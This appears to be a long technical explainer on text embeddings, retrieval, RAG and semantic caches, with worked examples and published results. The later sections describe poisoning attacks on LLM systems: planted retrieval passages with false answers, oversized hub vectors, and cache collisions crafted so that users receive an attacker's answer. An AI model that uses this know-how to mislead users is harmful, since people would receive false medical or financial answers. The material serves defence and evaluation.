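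Labelled pairs are expensive, so developers now generate many of them. Zhang and colleagues had a language model write about 150 million pairs, giving it a description of a likely reader for each document, and kept about 12 million of the best for a second stage of training. The Google team trained EmbeddingGemma 2 mostly by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the vectors of a larger one, here Gemini Embedding 2, and then switched to contrastive training. In a trial on images, video and scanned documents, more distillation left the score at 52.3, while contrastive training raised it to 55.5.

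### Cutting documents into chunks

Every encoder has a maximum input length, and software often drops any text beyond it. Microsoft's sample code for Harrier cuts each text off at 32,768 tokens, which is dozens of pages. With a limit that long, a builder could often embed a whole document at once. The argument for splitting it into smaller chunks is that unrelated material dilutes the vector.

In the clinic's three-number example, "Metformin may cause nausea" is at (0.6, 0.8, 0) and has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the query about side effects. If a chunk contains both that sentence and the opening hours, which are at (0, 0.6, 0.8), and its vector is roughly the average of the two, (0.3, 0.7, 0.4), its similarity to the query is only 0.77. The appointments page doesn't mention side effects, but its similarity is 0.864, so it now ranks above the chunk that contains the answer.

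Chunks can also be too small. A chunk that reads "It may cause nausea" is useless if the drug's name is in the previous chunk. Many builders let neighbouring chunks overlap, so that a sentence at a boundary appears whole in at least one. A manual of 10,000 tokens, cut into chunks of 400 with an overlap of 50, gives 29 chunks instead of 25. EmbeddingGemma 2 also has a field for the document's title in front of the text, which can add the name "metformin" to a chunk where the drug appears only as "it".

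The best size depends on the documents and the questions, so builders have to test different sizes on their own collection. Cutting at headings or paragraphs is usually a better start than cutting after a fixed number of tokens, because it is less likely to mix subjects.

### Instructions before the text

Which texts should be close together depends on the task. In a search, "side effects of metformin" should be near a leaflet that lists them. In a program that removes duplicate questions, it should be near "does metformin make you feel ill?" Many recent encoders therefore take a short instruction describing the task before the text.

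Zhang and colleagues put the instruction before the query and leave documents unchanged, so each document's stored vector can serve several tasks. Microsoft recommends the same in its documentation for Harrier, and warns that results get worse without the query's instruction. EmbeddingGemma 2 uses fixed prefixes for both queries and documents. Shanbhogue and colleagues randomly dropped the task description while training Gemini Embedding 2, so that the encoder would also work without one.

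The prefix changes the vector, so if a builder changes the document prefix partway through a collection, the earlier and later vectors are not quite comparable. To reproduce a stored vector, an auditor needs the original prefix as well as the text.

### Vectors that can be shortened

Shorter vectors take up less space and are faster to compare. But any number in an ordinary embedding may matter, so cutting off the last half can do a lot of damage. *Matryoshka Representation Learning* (2022), named after the Russian nesting dolls, introduced a way to train embeddings so that the first m numbers work as a vector on their own.

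The method applies the same loss at several lengths. *X-Embedding* (2026), which describes an encoder for patent search, uses the first 64 numbers and all 1,024. It rescales each version to length 1 and minimises a weighted sum:

L = λ L₆₄ + (1 − λ) L₁₀₂₄

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the short version counts. Both terms adjust the same encoder, so training moves the most useful information to the front. Lengths between the trained ones also work, according to *Matryoshka Representation Learning*.

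If we drop the third number in the clinic's example and rescale, the nausea document still scores 0.96, the appointments page rises from 0.864 to 0.93, and the opening hours rise from 0.36 to 0.60. The order stays the same, but the gap between first and second place shrinks from about 0.10 to 0.03.

Real encoders lose little accuracy when their vectors are first shortened. On a benchmark for searching program code, EmbeddingGemma 2 averages 78.7 with all 768 numbers, 77.2 with 512, 76.2 with 256 and 71.4 with 128. One task, matching questions to database commands, drops much further, falling from 72.5 to 61.1 when the vector is cut to 512. *WeMM-Embedding* (2026) reports that an encoder for images, video and text kept 98.7 per cent of its image and video performance with 256 of its 2,048 numbers. Retrieval suffered most, especially at 128 and 64, so an average that includes classification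 can understate the loss for a search system.

### Current encoders and the MTEB benchmark

Developers usually compare encoders on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a community-run set of tests with fixed datasets and scoring. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls it the de facto reference leaderboard. The multilingual version had 131 tasks when Zhang and colleagues used it, including search, classification, clustering and judging whether two sentences mean the same. The table gives the average score over all tasks. The number after each name is how many parameters (the values adjusted in training) the model has, in billions (B) or millions (M).

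| Encoder | Year | Dimensions | Maximum input (tokens) | Multilingual MTEB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Harrier 27B | 2026 | 5,376 | 32,768 | 74.3 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Embedding 8B | 2025 | 4,096 | 32,768 | 70.6 |
| Microsoft Harrier 0.6B | 2026 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 69.0 |
| Google Gemini Embedding | 2025 | 3,072 | 2,048 | 68.4 |
| Microsoft Harrier 270M | 2026 | 640 | 32,768 | 66.5 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Embedding 0.6B | 2025 | 1,024 | 32,768 | 64.3 |
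| Google EmbeddingGemma 2 (271M for text) | 2026 | 768 | 8,192 in training | 61.4 |

Gemini Embedding 2, the successor to the Google model in the fourth row, also has 3,072 dimensions and scores 69.9. Jina AI's *jina-embeddings-v5-text-small* (2026) scores 67.7 with 677 million parameters and accepts about 32,000 tokens.

Microsoft (2026) reported that Harrier ranked first on the multilingual leaderboard on April 6, 2026. Part of its lead may come from training on datasets used in the benchmark. In the copy of the leaderboard in The Decoder's *Microsoft's Bing team open-sources "Harrier" embedding model*, the largest Harrier is 78 per cent "zero-shot", meaning that its developers did not train it on the datasets for 78 per cent of the benchmark. Qwen3-Embedding 8B is 99 per cent zero-shot. The same copy lists Harrier's maximum input as 131,072 tokens, four times the figure in Microsoft's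 documentation. The lower figure is safer to plan with.

*On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) points out that rankings also depend on how people combine the scores. EmbeddingGemma 2 beats its predecessor by 61.36 to 61.15 when every task counts equally, but loses by 53.82 to 54.31 when every type of task counts equally. Although EmbeddingGemma 2 is last in the table above, it beats the small Qwen3 encoder on code by 78.7 to 75.4.

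For a search system, the retrieval score is more informative than the overall average. *Beyond Multilingual Averages* (2026) describes a Portuguese encoder that compares sentences well but is weak at retrieval, probably because it accepts only 128 tokens. No MTEB task measures how much of a text someone could recover from its vector, or how easily planted text could reach the top of the search results.

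### Short, early and literal matches

A good benchmark average can also hide systematic errors. Fayyaz and colleagues tested what raises a passage's score besides containing the answer. They used Re-DocRED, a collection of Wikipedia articles with labelled facts, such as where Albert Einstein studied. They turned each fact into a question with a template and used the labels to identify the sentence containing the answer. Each test used 250 questions and compared the scores of paired passages that differed in one property.

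All the encoders in the main comparison scored passages higher when the answer came at the beginning than when it came further down. They also scored the answer sentence higher on its own than when the rest of its article followed it, and scored passages higher if they repeated the name in the question. Matching the question's exact spelling of the name also raised the score. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", a passage about "Seyhun" scored higher than the same passage about "Houshang Seyhoun".

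The team reports these effects as t-statistics, the average difference in score divided by its standard error. A large t can come from a small but very consistent difference. When the question used a short form of a name, switching the passage from the short form to the long one gave t = 14.4 for the version of Contriever with further training and 16.6 for Dragon+, one of the best encoders in the comparison. With 250 questions, the average difference is about one standard deviation, which is substantial, but t doesn't measure how many places a passage would lose in a real search.

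The most striking test combined several of these properties in a choice between two passages. The first repeated the name from the question twice and added a sentence that mentioned it without giving the answer. The second contained the answer between two copies of the same four unrelated sentences. For a question about the publisher of the video game Assassin's Creed Unity, the first passage gave the title several times and mentioned mixed reviews, while the second named Ubisoft in the middle of a description of a Nigerian town. The eight models favoured the passage with the answer in between 0.4 per cent (1 of 250) and 8.0 per cent (20 of 250) of pairs, compared with the 50 per cent expected from picking at random.

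The test is deliberately unfair, since hardly anyone writes a passage that is half a fact about a video game and half Nigerian geography. But careless chunking can produce similar passages by joining the end of one section to the start of another. The test also predates the 2026 encoders. Size alone did not solve the problem, because the best result came from ReasonIR-8B, which has eight billion parameters.

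Fayyaz and colleagues attribute the preference for short passages to pooling, which lets unrelated sentences "pollute" the single vector. That fits the clinic's diluted chunk, but pooling can't be the whole explanation, because ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for every token, favoured the answer in only 7.6 per cent of pairs. Training also seems to contribute. Fayyaz and colleagues cite Coelho and colleagues (2024), who found that the preference for early positions appears during contrastive training and grows with further training on MS MARCO, a popular set of search queries.

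These errors also affect RAG. GPT-4o answered 93.6 per cent of the questions correctly when it received the passage with the answer. With the misleading passage, its accuracy fell to about the same level as with no passage. The team then added a sentence with a plausible but false answer to the misleading passage. The encoders scored this version above the passage with the correct answer in every pair, and the language models did worse than with no passage, by 34 per cent according to the team's summary. An attacker who can add documents could exploit the same properties without knowing the encoder's internals.

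Builders can correct some of these errors with a reranker, a second model that processes the query and a passage together, so neither has to fit into a single vector. The Qwen3 reranker computes the probability of answering "yes" when asked whether the passage meets the query. Running a reranker on millions of passages is too slow, so systems normally apply it only to the best results of the vector search. If the passage with the answer is not among those results, the reranker cannot find it.

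## Measuring closeness, and what closeness fails to show

The clinic's searches have ranked texts by cosine so far. Vector databases usually offer the plain dot product and the Euclidean distance as well. The Euclidean distance ‖a − b‖ is the straight-line distance between the tips of two arrows, and multiplying out its square shows how it relates to the dot product:

‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2(a · b)

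If both vectors have length 1, the right-hand side is 2 − 2 cos(a, b). A higher cosine then means a shorter distance, so all three measures give the same ranking. For the metformin query, the squared distance is 0.08 to the nausea document, 0.272 to the appointments page and 1.28 to the opening hours.

The agreement breaks down when lengths differ. Take a query at (1, 0) and three stored vectors:

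| Stored vector | Length | Dot product | Cosine | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (3, 4) | 5 | **3** | 0.6 | 4.47 |
| B: (0.2, 0) | 0.2 | 0.2 | **1** | 0.80 |
| C: (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | **0.63** |

Each measure gives a different closest match (in bold). A has the highest dot product only because it is long. Builders should normally use the measure used to train the encoder, which the documentation usually states.

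Vector length also matters for security. If the clinic's database ranks by dot product, someone with write access could store a vector ten times the normal length, such as (8, 6, 0). For a query at (0, 0.6, 0.8), the position of the opening hours, the planted vector scores 3.6, while the genuine page scores 1. The planted vector would rank first in many unrelated searches, which makes it a hub. Scaling every vector to length 1 when it enters the database prevents this attack, and an auditor can check the lengths of the stored vectors in minutes.

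### Why a raw score has no fixed meaning

A cosine of 0.8 can mean a close paraphrase for one encoder and two unrelated texts for another. One reason is that the loss in contrastive training depends only on the differences between a query's scores. Scores of 0.8 for the matching text and 0.6 and 0.3 for two non-matching texts give the same loss as 0.5, 0.3 and 0. Training therefore puts the matching text above the others, but this loss does not determine how high the scores are overall.

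Vectors can also crowd together. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are perpendicular, so their cosine is 0. Adding 3 to the third coordinate of each raises their cosine to 0.9. Even (1, 0, 0) and its opposite, (−1, 0, 0), have a cosine of 0.8 after the same change, because all the vectors now lie in a narrow cone around the third axis.

In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that word vectors were bunched into a narrow cone in almost every layer of the language models BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average cosine between two random words would be 0, but in GPT-2's last layer it was close to 1.

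Those vectors came from inside models that nobody had trained for search. Contrastive training spreads vectors out, according to *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025), but recent encoders still differ in how evenly they fill the space, and an even spread is not best for every task. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) examined word vectors in Llama language models and found that versions combining contrastive training with attention in both directions controlled the crowding best.

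*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) recommends checking each encoder for this crowding, technically called anisotropy, before relying on cosine. For a rough check, a builder can embed a thousand random pairs of unrelated texts from the collection and average their cosine scores. If the average is 0.7, a score of 0.8 is not strong evidence that two texts are related.

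Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that in some models the cosine is partly an arbitrary result of training. Word2vec can illustrate this, because its loss depends only on the dot products between v vectors and u vectors. Suppose two words have the v vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every v by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every u by 3, no dot product between a v and a u changes, so the model fits the text equally well. But the cosine between the two words becomes 0.8, or −0.8 if we instead divide the v coordinates and multiply the u coordinates.

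Steck and colleagues derived this for linear models, where the regularisation (a penalty that keeps the numbers small) can determine which version training produces. They expect similar hidden effects in deep networks. The example above doesn't directly apply to encoders whose loss contains the cosine, because stretching a coordinate would change that loss.

Even within one encoder, scores may not be comparable across texts. Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) found in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* that cosine similarity between BERT embeddings understates how similar frequent words are, compared with human judgements.

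### Setting a threshold from labelled pairs

Ranking needs only the order of the scores, but some decisions need a cut-off. The clinic might want to know whether a new question repeats an old one. To choose a threshold, staff collect pairs of real questions, label each pair by whether one answer would serve both, and count the errors at several cut-offs. Here are invented results for 100 pairs of each kind:

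| Threshold | False accepts (different questions above it) | False rejects (repeats below it) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 46 | 3 |
| 0.85 | 27 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 12 | 24 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 55 |

If both errors are equally bad, thresholds of 0.85 and 0.90 tie at 36 errors. If a wrong answer is ten times as bad as a missed repeat, 0.95 is best, with a weighted error total of 95 compared with 144 at 0.90.

The table has equal numbers of repeated and different questions, which is rare in real traffic. Suppose that only 100 of the next 1,000 questions repeat an old one. At a threshold of 0.90, 76 of them correctly get a stored answer, but 108 of the other 900 (12 per cent) wrongly get one too. Most of the reused answers are then wrong, even though the threshold looked respectable in the table.

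The sample is also small, so four errors in 100 pairs could reflect a true error rate anywhere from about 1 to 10 per cent. A threshold holds only for the encoder, prefix and vector length used to set it. *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025) adds that some types of content need a higher threshold than ordinary prose.

### Negation, numbers and who did what to whom

Suppose an outdated page in the clinic's collection reads "Metformin does not cause nausea", and its vector is (0.7, 0.7, 0.14). Its cosine with "Metformin may cause nausea" is 0.98. It also scores 0.98 with the patient's query about side effects, so it ranks above the correct leaflet, which scores 0.96. These numbers are invented, but real embeddings can also place contradictory sentences close together when they share a subject and most of their words.

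*Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose encoders fail even a simple three-sentence test of negation, and it proposes an add-on to correct this. *Sentence Smith* (2025) made controlled edits to sentences and tested whether encoders still placed the original closer to a paraphrase than to the edited version. Its table of confusions lists 29.17 per cent for negation, 20.84 per cent for swapping roles (as in "the nurse called the patient" and "the patient called the nurse"), and about 9 per cent for replacing a word with a more general one. The table's caption presents these figures as the share of cases in which an edit fools an encoder, but the text treats the last as a share of all confusions, so the order is more reliable than the exact rates. Many encoders coped moderately well with negation, but a few scored 40 per cent or less, which is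 worse than guessing.

Embeddings can also fail to reflect differences between numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 widely used encoders on synthetic financial texts, using details such as whether a market share grew by 2 per cent or 20. The encoders generally captured such details poorly. In a clinic, the same weakness could lead to confusion between two doses of the same drug.

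The vector may still contain the information about negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied encoders that place images and texts in one space and measured how far adding "not" moves a text's vector. The shift was 31 per cent of the vector's length, and its direction was fairly consistent from one concept to another (an average cosine of 0.62). But two unit vectors that far apart still have a cosine of about 0.95, by the formula at the start of this section. The paper concludes that these encoders represent negation and that the failure comes from how systems use the similarity score. Other wordings had weaker effects, and "no" had the weakest of the four tested.

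Progress since then is clearest in rerankers. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated an earlier benchmark of negation in search, on which most systems had done no better than random ranking. It added newer systems and a second set of queries that exclude something. Only two types of system did reasonably well on both: cross-encoders, the kind of reranker described earlier, and language models that rank a whole list of results at once. These language models did best on the original benchmark, though still worse than people. These 2025 studies predate encoders such as Harrier and EmbeddingGemma 2, so builders who use those should test them on a few dozen such pairs written from their own documents.

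### Reusing old answers: the semantic cache

A semantic cache stores each question's vector with the language model's answer. If a new question's vector is close enough to a stored one, the user gets the old answer, and the operator saves the time and cost of running the model.

Microsoft Azure, Amazon's AWS and Alibaba offer semantic caches, and GPTCache is a popular open-source one. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists default cosine thresholds of 0.8 for Azure and 0.75 for AWS. GPTCache also uses 0.8, but applies it to the score from a second model that rechecks the best candidates. In the clinic's example, "side effects of metformin" and "appointments for diabetes patients" have a cosine of 0.864. This is above Azure's default, so a patient who asks about appointments could receive a list of side effects.

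Raising the threshold removes only some bad matches, because a bad match can be closer than a good one. "What are the side effects of metformin in children?" may be closer to a stored question about the drug's side effects than "Does metformin make you feel ill?" is, even though the stored answer fits only the question about feeling ill. Any threshold that accepts that question then also accepts the one about children.

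Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity Is Not Validity*, measured how often this happens with real prompts. They replayed three public collections through a cache with a threshold of 0.90, using the e5 encoder, and counted a reuse as valid if the collection's labels put both prompts in the same group. The share of invalid reuses was 84.2 per cent for 63,796 chat prompts, 85.8 per cent for 60,000 search queries and 46.7 per cent for 45,000 classification prompts. The encoder may explain part of this, since 0.90 is not a strict threshold if e5's vectors are all close together.

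A result in Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) shows why a high hit rate (the share of questions answered from the cache) should worry an operator:

share of hits that are wrong ≥ 1 − (share of questions that can validly reuse an answer) / (hit rate)

If only 10 per cent of questions can validly reuse a stored answer, but the cache reuses one for 40 per cent of all questions, at least three quarters of the reused answers are wrong. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested caches on an extreme case, 10,000 synthetic prompts that shared a structure but never repeated, and every answer that GPTCache reused was wrong.

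Failing to reuse a stored answer, by contrast, only requires one more call to the model. *MeanCache* (2024) therefore prioritized avoiding wrong hits, and in one comparison it produced 3 wrong hits to GPTCache's 54.

Newer caches let the operator set the largest acceptable share of questions that receive a wrong stored answer. For each stored question, vCache learns how similar a new question must be before the stored answer is safe to reuse. It learns this by comparing answers when it sends a new question to the model instead of reusing the stored answer.

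Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, compared such designs on five streams of questions with error budgets of 0.5, 1 and 2 per cent. A fixed threshold of 0.99 stayed within the budget in only 10 of the 15 settings and overshot it by up to five times. vCache stayed within it in 14, and Cui and colleagues' own design, Surplus, did so in all 15. Surplus pools evidence from questions with the same meaning and checks a random sample of would-be cache hits by sending them to the model.

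Staying within the budget removes much of the saving. With a fixed threshold of 0.97, the cache answered 23.2 per cent of web search queries but exceeded the 1 per cent budget. It answered 6.9 per cent with Surplus and 3.5 per cent with vCache.

An error budget of this kind also limits only how often reused answers differ from the model's own, not how often they are wrong. *Many Steps into One* (2026) rebuilt vCache and checked its reused answers against the correct ones on tasks that the model often got wrong. Between 62 and 92 per cent of the reused answers were incorrect, because the cache had repeated the model's mistakes.

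### Planting an answer in the cache

An attacker can also make two questions collide on purpose. The attacker asks a question that combines a rewording of the target question with text that steers the model towards a chosen answer. The cache stores the model's response under a vector close to that of the target question. When someone later asks the target question, the cache returns the attacker's answer. In one scenario from Wu and colleagues' study, a parent asks whether a child may take aspirin and gets a reassuring reply.

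The attacker needs only an ordinary account. Wu and colleagues made 500 attempts per setting on the three commercial services, without knowing the encoders' internals, and 76 to 93 per cent succeeded, depending on the service and the method. In a smaller test on GPTCache, they poisoned 20 questions and then asked 20 rewordings of each. On average, 95.7 per cent of the rewordings returned the planted answer. The success rate stayed roughly stable as they raised the threshold to 0.95, then fell sharply above that. Entries expire, after ten seconds by default on Alibaba's service, so an attacker has to keep planting them.

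*From Similarity to Vulnerability* goes further and makes texts with unrelated meanings collide. Its program searches for an ending that moves a malicious prompt's vector close to that of the target question. In tests with 50 ordinary questions, the target system reused the planted entry in 86.9 per cent of cases when the program tested its candidate endings on that system, and in 83.1 per cent when it did most of its testing on a public encoder. Endings prepared on one encoder worked on a different one in 50 to 87 per cent of cases, so keeping the encoder's identity secret gives only partial protection. In a demonstration, a user asked a trading assistant for market news and it executed a stored order to sell 5,000 shares.

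The paper attributes the problem to the difference between semantic caches and cryptographic hashes described earlier. Unlike a hash, a semantic cache has to keep similar inputs together to save any computation.

### What the safeguards cost

*Similarity Is Not Validity* compared eight safeguards on about 2,400 planted entries, with each safeguard set to reject about 5 per cent of valid reuses. A fluent attack works a false claim into a natural-sounding question, an appended attack adds the false answer to the question, and an optimised attack uses an ending found by automated search.

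| Safeguard | Fluent: blocked | Appended: blocked | Optimised: blocked | Added time per reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher threshold | 24.0% | 37.2% | 95.5% | none |
| Rejecting unnatural text (perplexity) | 4.6% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 78.7 ms |
| Agreement of three encoders | 31.3% | 36.1% | 98.6% | 20.8 ms |
| Secret text added before embedding (salting) | 37.5% | 61.4% | 100% | none |
| Harmful-text check on shortened questions | 30.0% | 45.4% | 100% | 57.1 ms |
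| LaCache: comparing the start of a fresh answer | 39.3% | 36.8% | 100% | 108.5 ms |
| Language model as judge | 72.3% | 69.5% | 100% | 4,440 ms |
| Deletion Gain with answer check | 82.0% | 95.6% | 98.2% | 0.021 ms |

The judge was the best of the existing methods, but it takes more than four seconds, which is too slow for a cache. The team's method, Deletion Gain, removes parts of the stored question and measures whether the remainder is closer to the new one. Removing words from a genuine paraphrase usually moves it further away, whereas a planted question often moves closer because the removed part was the steering text. The method then checks whether the removed words affected the stored answer, so that a harmless "please answer briefly" doesn't count against an entry. The method is fast because it computes the extra vectors in advance, and these take up 11 to 104 kilobytes per entry.

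Its inventors ran this comparison and also devised the fluent attack, so independent tests would be useful. The method also works poorly against accidental collisions. On the chat prompts, it rejected 30.6 per cent of reuses, most of them invalid. Since 84.2 per cent of all the reuses were invalid, nearly four in five of those it accepted would still have been wrong.

The perfect score for salting on optimised attacks also needs caution, because in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, which shares several authors, salting lowered the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points.

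Operators can stop attacks between users altogether by giving each user a separate cache or by not caching. *LaCache* (2026) notes that turning the cache off prevents collisions but loses all the savings. Separate caches also lose much of the savings, since one person seldom asks the same thing twice.

The clinic should at least keep separate caches for groups with different permissions. Otherwise the cache could store an answer to a nurse's question that was based on the internal note about the overdose, then give it to a patient who asks something similar, without running the permission filter. The clinic could also store only answers that staff have verified. *Many Steps into One* tested a cache that reused verified answers only when a question was repeated exactly. The cache returned almost no outdated answers, but it could answer only 13 per cent of questions directly.

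## Choosing the number of dimensions

Shortening an encoder's vectors reduces accuracy, though only slightly with Matryoshka training. But vectors can be so short that no encoder, however well trained, can make a search return the right documents.

Suppose ten documents have two-dimensional vectors, spaced evenly around a circle and numbered 1 to 10 in order. A query is also a point on the circle, so its two nearest documents are always neighbours, such as 3 and 4. There are 10 pairs of neighbours but 45 pairs of documents, so 35 pairs can never be the top two results. Documents 3 and 8, for example, lie on opposite sides, so a search has to return at least six documents to include both. Moving the documents changes which ones are neighbours, but ten points on a circle never have more than 10 neighbouring pairs.

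### The rank of the relevance matrix

A relevance matrix is a table of what a search should return, with a row for each query and a column for each document. An entry is 1 if the document is relevant to the query and 0 if it is not. If there are ten documents and one query for each pair of them, the matrix has 45 rows and 10 columns, with two 1s in each row. The search produces a second table of the same shape, which contains the dot products of the query and document vectors. The search succeeds if the relevant documents have higher dot products than the others in every row.

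The length of the vectors limits which score tables are possible. The rank of a table is the smallest number of its rows from which we can build all the others by scaling and adding. A table of dot products between vectors of dimension d has a rank of at most d. We therefore need to know how low the rank of a score table can be if, in every row, the items marked 1 must score higher than the items marked 0.

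Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, connected the number of dimensions a search needs to an older question about sign rank. The sign rank of a relevance matrix is the lowest rank of any matrix that has positive numbers where the relevance matrix has 1s and negative numbers where it has 0s. The search needs either that many dimensions or one fewer.

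The first version of Weller and colleagues' paper, from August 2025, based its theoretical limit on this argument. A later version moves it to an appendix. The proof is correct, but, as they acknowledge in the appendix, in 1985 mathematicians had already determined the sign rank of the table containing every combination of relevant documents. That rank depends only on k, the number of relevant documents per query, so it does not grow with the collection.

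### Why five numbers can be enough

For pairs, k is 2, and five numbers per document are enough for a collection of any size. Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, set out the 1985 construction, which uses 2k + 1 dimensions. Each document gets a number t, here simply 1 to 10, and the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). A query vector contains the coefficients of a polynomial, so its dot product with a document is the polynomial's value at t. To return documents 3 and 8, we need a polynomial that is positive at 3 and 8 and negative at the other eight numbers, such as

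score(t) = −(t − 2.5)(t − 3.5)(t − 7.5)(t − 8.5)

Documents 3 and 8 both score 6.2, and the rest score between −11.8 and −183. We can separate any other pair from the rest too, because doing so takes at most four sign changes, which a polynomial of degree four can have.

These scores become useless once the vectors have length 1. Document 8 then scores about 0.000002, barely above the cut-off of zero. Better values of t help, but for pairs among a million documents, Bangachev and colleagues guarantee that this construction keeps scores only about 4 × 10⁻²⁶ from the cut-off. Ordinary 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so rounding would scramble the ranking.

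### The margin

A set of vectors has margin m if, for every query, each relevant document scores at least m above a cut-off and each irrelevant one at least m below it. In the clinic's example, the nausea document scores 0.96 and the appointments page 0.864. If only the nausea document is relevant, the margin for that query is half the difference between these scores, or 0.048. A larger margin makes the ranking less sensitive to rounding and small changes of wording.

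The later version of Weller and colleagues' paper has a new theorem that takes the margin into account. If a search must be able to return every combination of k out of n documents with margin m, then

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/m)

where C(n, k) is the number of combinations. Bangachev and colleagues, who later improved on this bound, credit it to Weller and colleagues.

The proof counts how many query vectors fit into the space. For any two different combinations, some document i is only in the first and some document j is only in the second. Document i must score at least 2m above j for the first query and at least 2m below j for the second. Since the vectors for i and j are at most 2 apart, the two query vectors must be at least 2m apart. Balls of radius m around the query vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + m. Volume in d dimensions grows with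 the d-th power of the radius, so at most ((1 + m)/m)ᵈ balls fit. That number must be at least C(n, k), and taking logarithms gives the bound.

For a million documents, k = 2 and m = 0.1, there are about 500 billion pairs. So d must be at least ln(500 billion) / ln 11 = 26.94 / 2.40 ≈ 11.2, which rounds up to 12 dimensions. Most encoders have at least several hundred.

This is only a minimum, and the proof does not show that 12 dimensions would work. Bangachev and colleagues proved that a dimension proportional to k log(n/k) is both necessary and sufficient for a margin close to the best possible. Because of the logarithm, going from a million documents to a billion raises the requirement for pairs by only about half. But the theorem gives only the rate of growth, not a practical constant, so a builder can't use it to choose between 500 dimensions and 1,000.

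Their work also casts doubt on the most alarming numbers in Weller and colleagues' paper. For a million documents and a margin of 0.1, the paper lists a minimum of 425 dimensions when each query has 100 relevant documents, and 3,296 when it has 1,000. But no number of dimensions can give a margin much above 1/(2√k), where k is the number of relevant documents per query. That limit is 0.05 for 100 relevant documents and 0.016 for 1,000, so vectors with a margin of 0.1 don't exist in either case. At a margin of 0.05, the formula gives 335 dimensions for 100 relevant documents instead of 425.

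A narrower form of the original claim is still true. At any fixed dimension and margin, a large enough collection has combinations of documents that no query can return. This could matter for queries with hundreds of relevant documents, such as a request for every letter that mentions metformin. For queries with only a few, the proven minimum number of dimensions is far below what encoders already use. Users never ask for every combination, although queries that join conditions with "and" or "or" can group documents that have little else in common.

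### Optimising the vectors directly

Weller and colleagues also looked for the limit experimentally. They trained the query and document vectors directly on the correct answers, without text or an encoder. For each number of dimensions, they added documents until training could no longer make every pair retrievable. This happened at 10 documents with four dimensions, 47 with 12 and 626 with 45. The cubic curve they fitted to these results predicts failure at 1.7 million documents for 768 dimensions and 250 million for 4,096. They argued from this that even the longest vectors in use cannot represent all combinations of documents at the scale of the web.

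The curve is extrapolated far beyond its last measured point, which is at 45 dimensions. The results also depend on the training method as well as the limits of the space. With five dimensions, training failed at 14 documents, although the polynomial construction shows that five dimensions are enough for any number of documents.

Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with two losses. The contrastive loss, which Weller and colleagues had used, gave a similar curve. The other was a sigmoid loss, which resembles word2vec's negative sampling in judging each query–document pair separately. It needed close to five dimensions almost regardless of the number of documents, and its margins were consistently larger. The cubic curve therefore describes what one loss achieves, and it should not be used to work out how many documents an encoder can handle. (The sigmoid loss may have no such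 advantage on real text, which neither experiment used.)

### The LIMIT dataset

Weller and colleagues built a dataset called LIMIT to test real encoders. It has 50,000 short documents, each listing fewer than 50 things that an invented person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes apples?" Exactly two documents answer each query. All the answers come from 46 of the documents, which form 1,035 pairs, so the 1,000 queries cover nearly every pair. A small version contains only those 46 documents.

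The table gives recall, the share of relevant documents that appear among the top results. BM25 is a standard formula for keyword search that gives rare words more weight. GTE-ModernColBERT is a multi-vector model, which keeps one vector per token.

| System | Dimensions | LIMIT, top 2 | LIMIT, top 100 | Small version, top 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snowflake Arctic L | 1,024 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 19.4% |
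| Qwen3 Embedding | 4,096 | 0.8% | 4.8% | 19.0% |
| E5-Mistral 7B | 4,096 | 1.3% | 8.3% | 29.5% |
| Gemini Embedding | 3,072 | 1.6% | 10.0% | 33.7% |
| GritLM 7B | 4,096 | 2.4% | 12.9% | 38.4% |
| Promptriever 8B | 4,096 | 3.0% | 18.9% | 54.3% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT | one vector per token | 23.1% | 54.8% | 83.5% |
| BM25 | one per vocabulary word | 85.7% | 93.6% | 97.8% |

These are very poor results for a task that a child could do with a word search. Scores on ordinary benchmarks did not predict them. Qwen3 Embedding had the best average of the six single-vector encoders on a popular retrieval benchmark, but nearly the worst score here. Training a further encoder on similar examples barely helped, raising its recall in the top ten from almost zero to at most 2.8 per cent.

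But a lack of dimensions doesn't explain the failure. Weller and colleagues' own directly optimised vectors handled all pairs of 46 documents with 12 dimensions. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested real encoders by leaving their document vectors unchanged and calculating the best query vector from the known answers. On LIMIT, these query vectors retrieved every relevant document, both with the 768 dimensions of a small, older encoder and with the 2,560 of a Qwen3 model. Suitable query positions therefore existed, but the encoders did not place the queries there.

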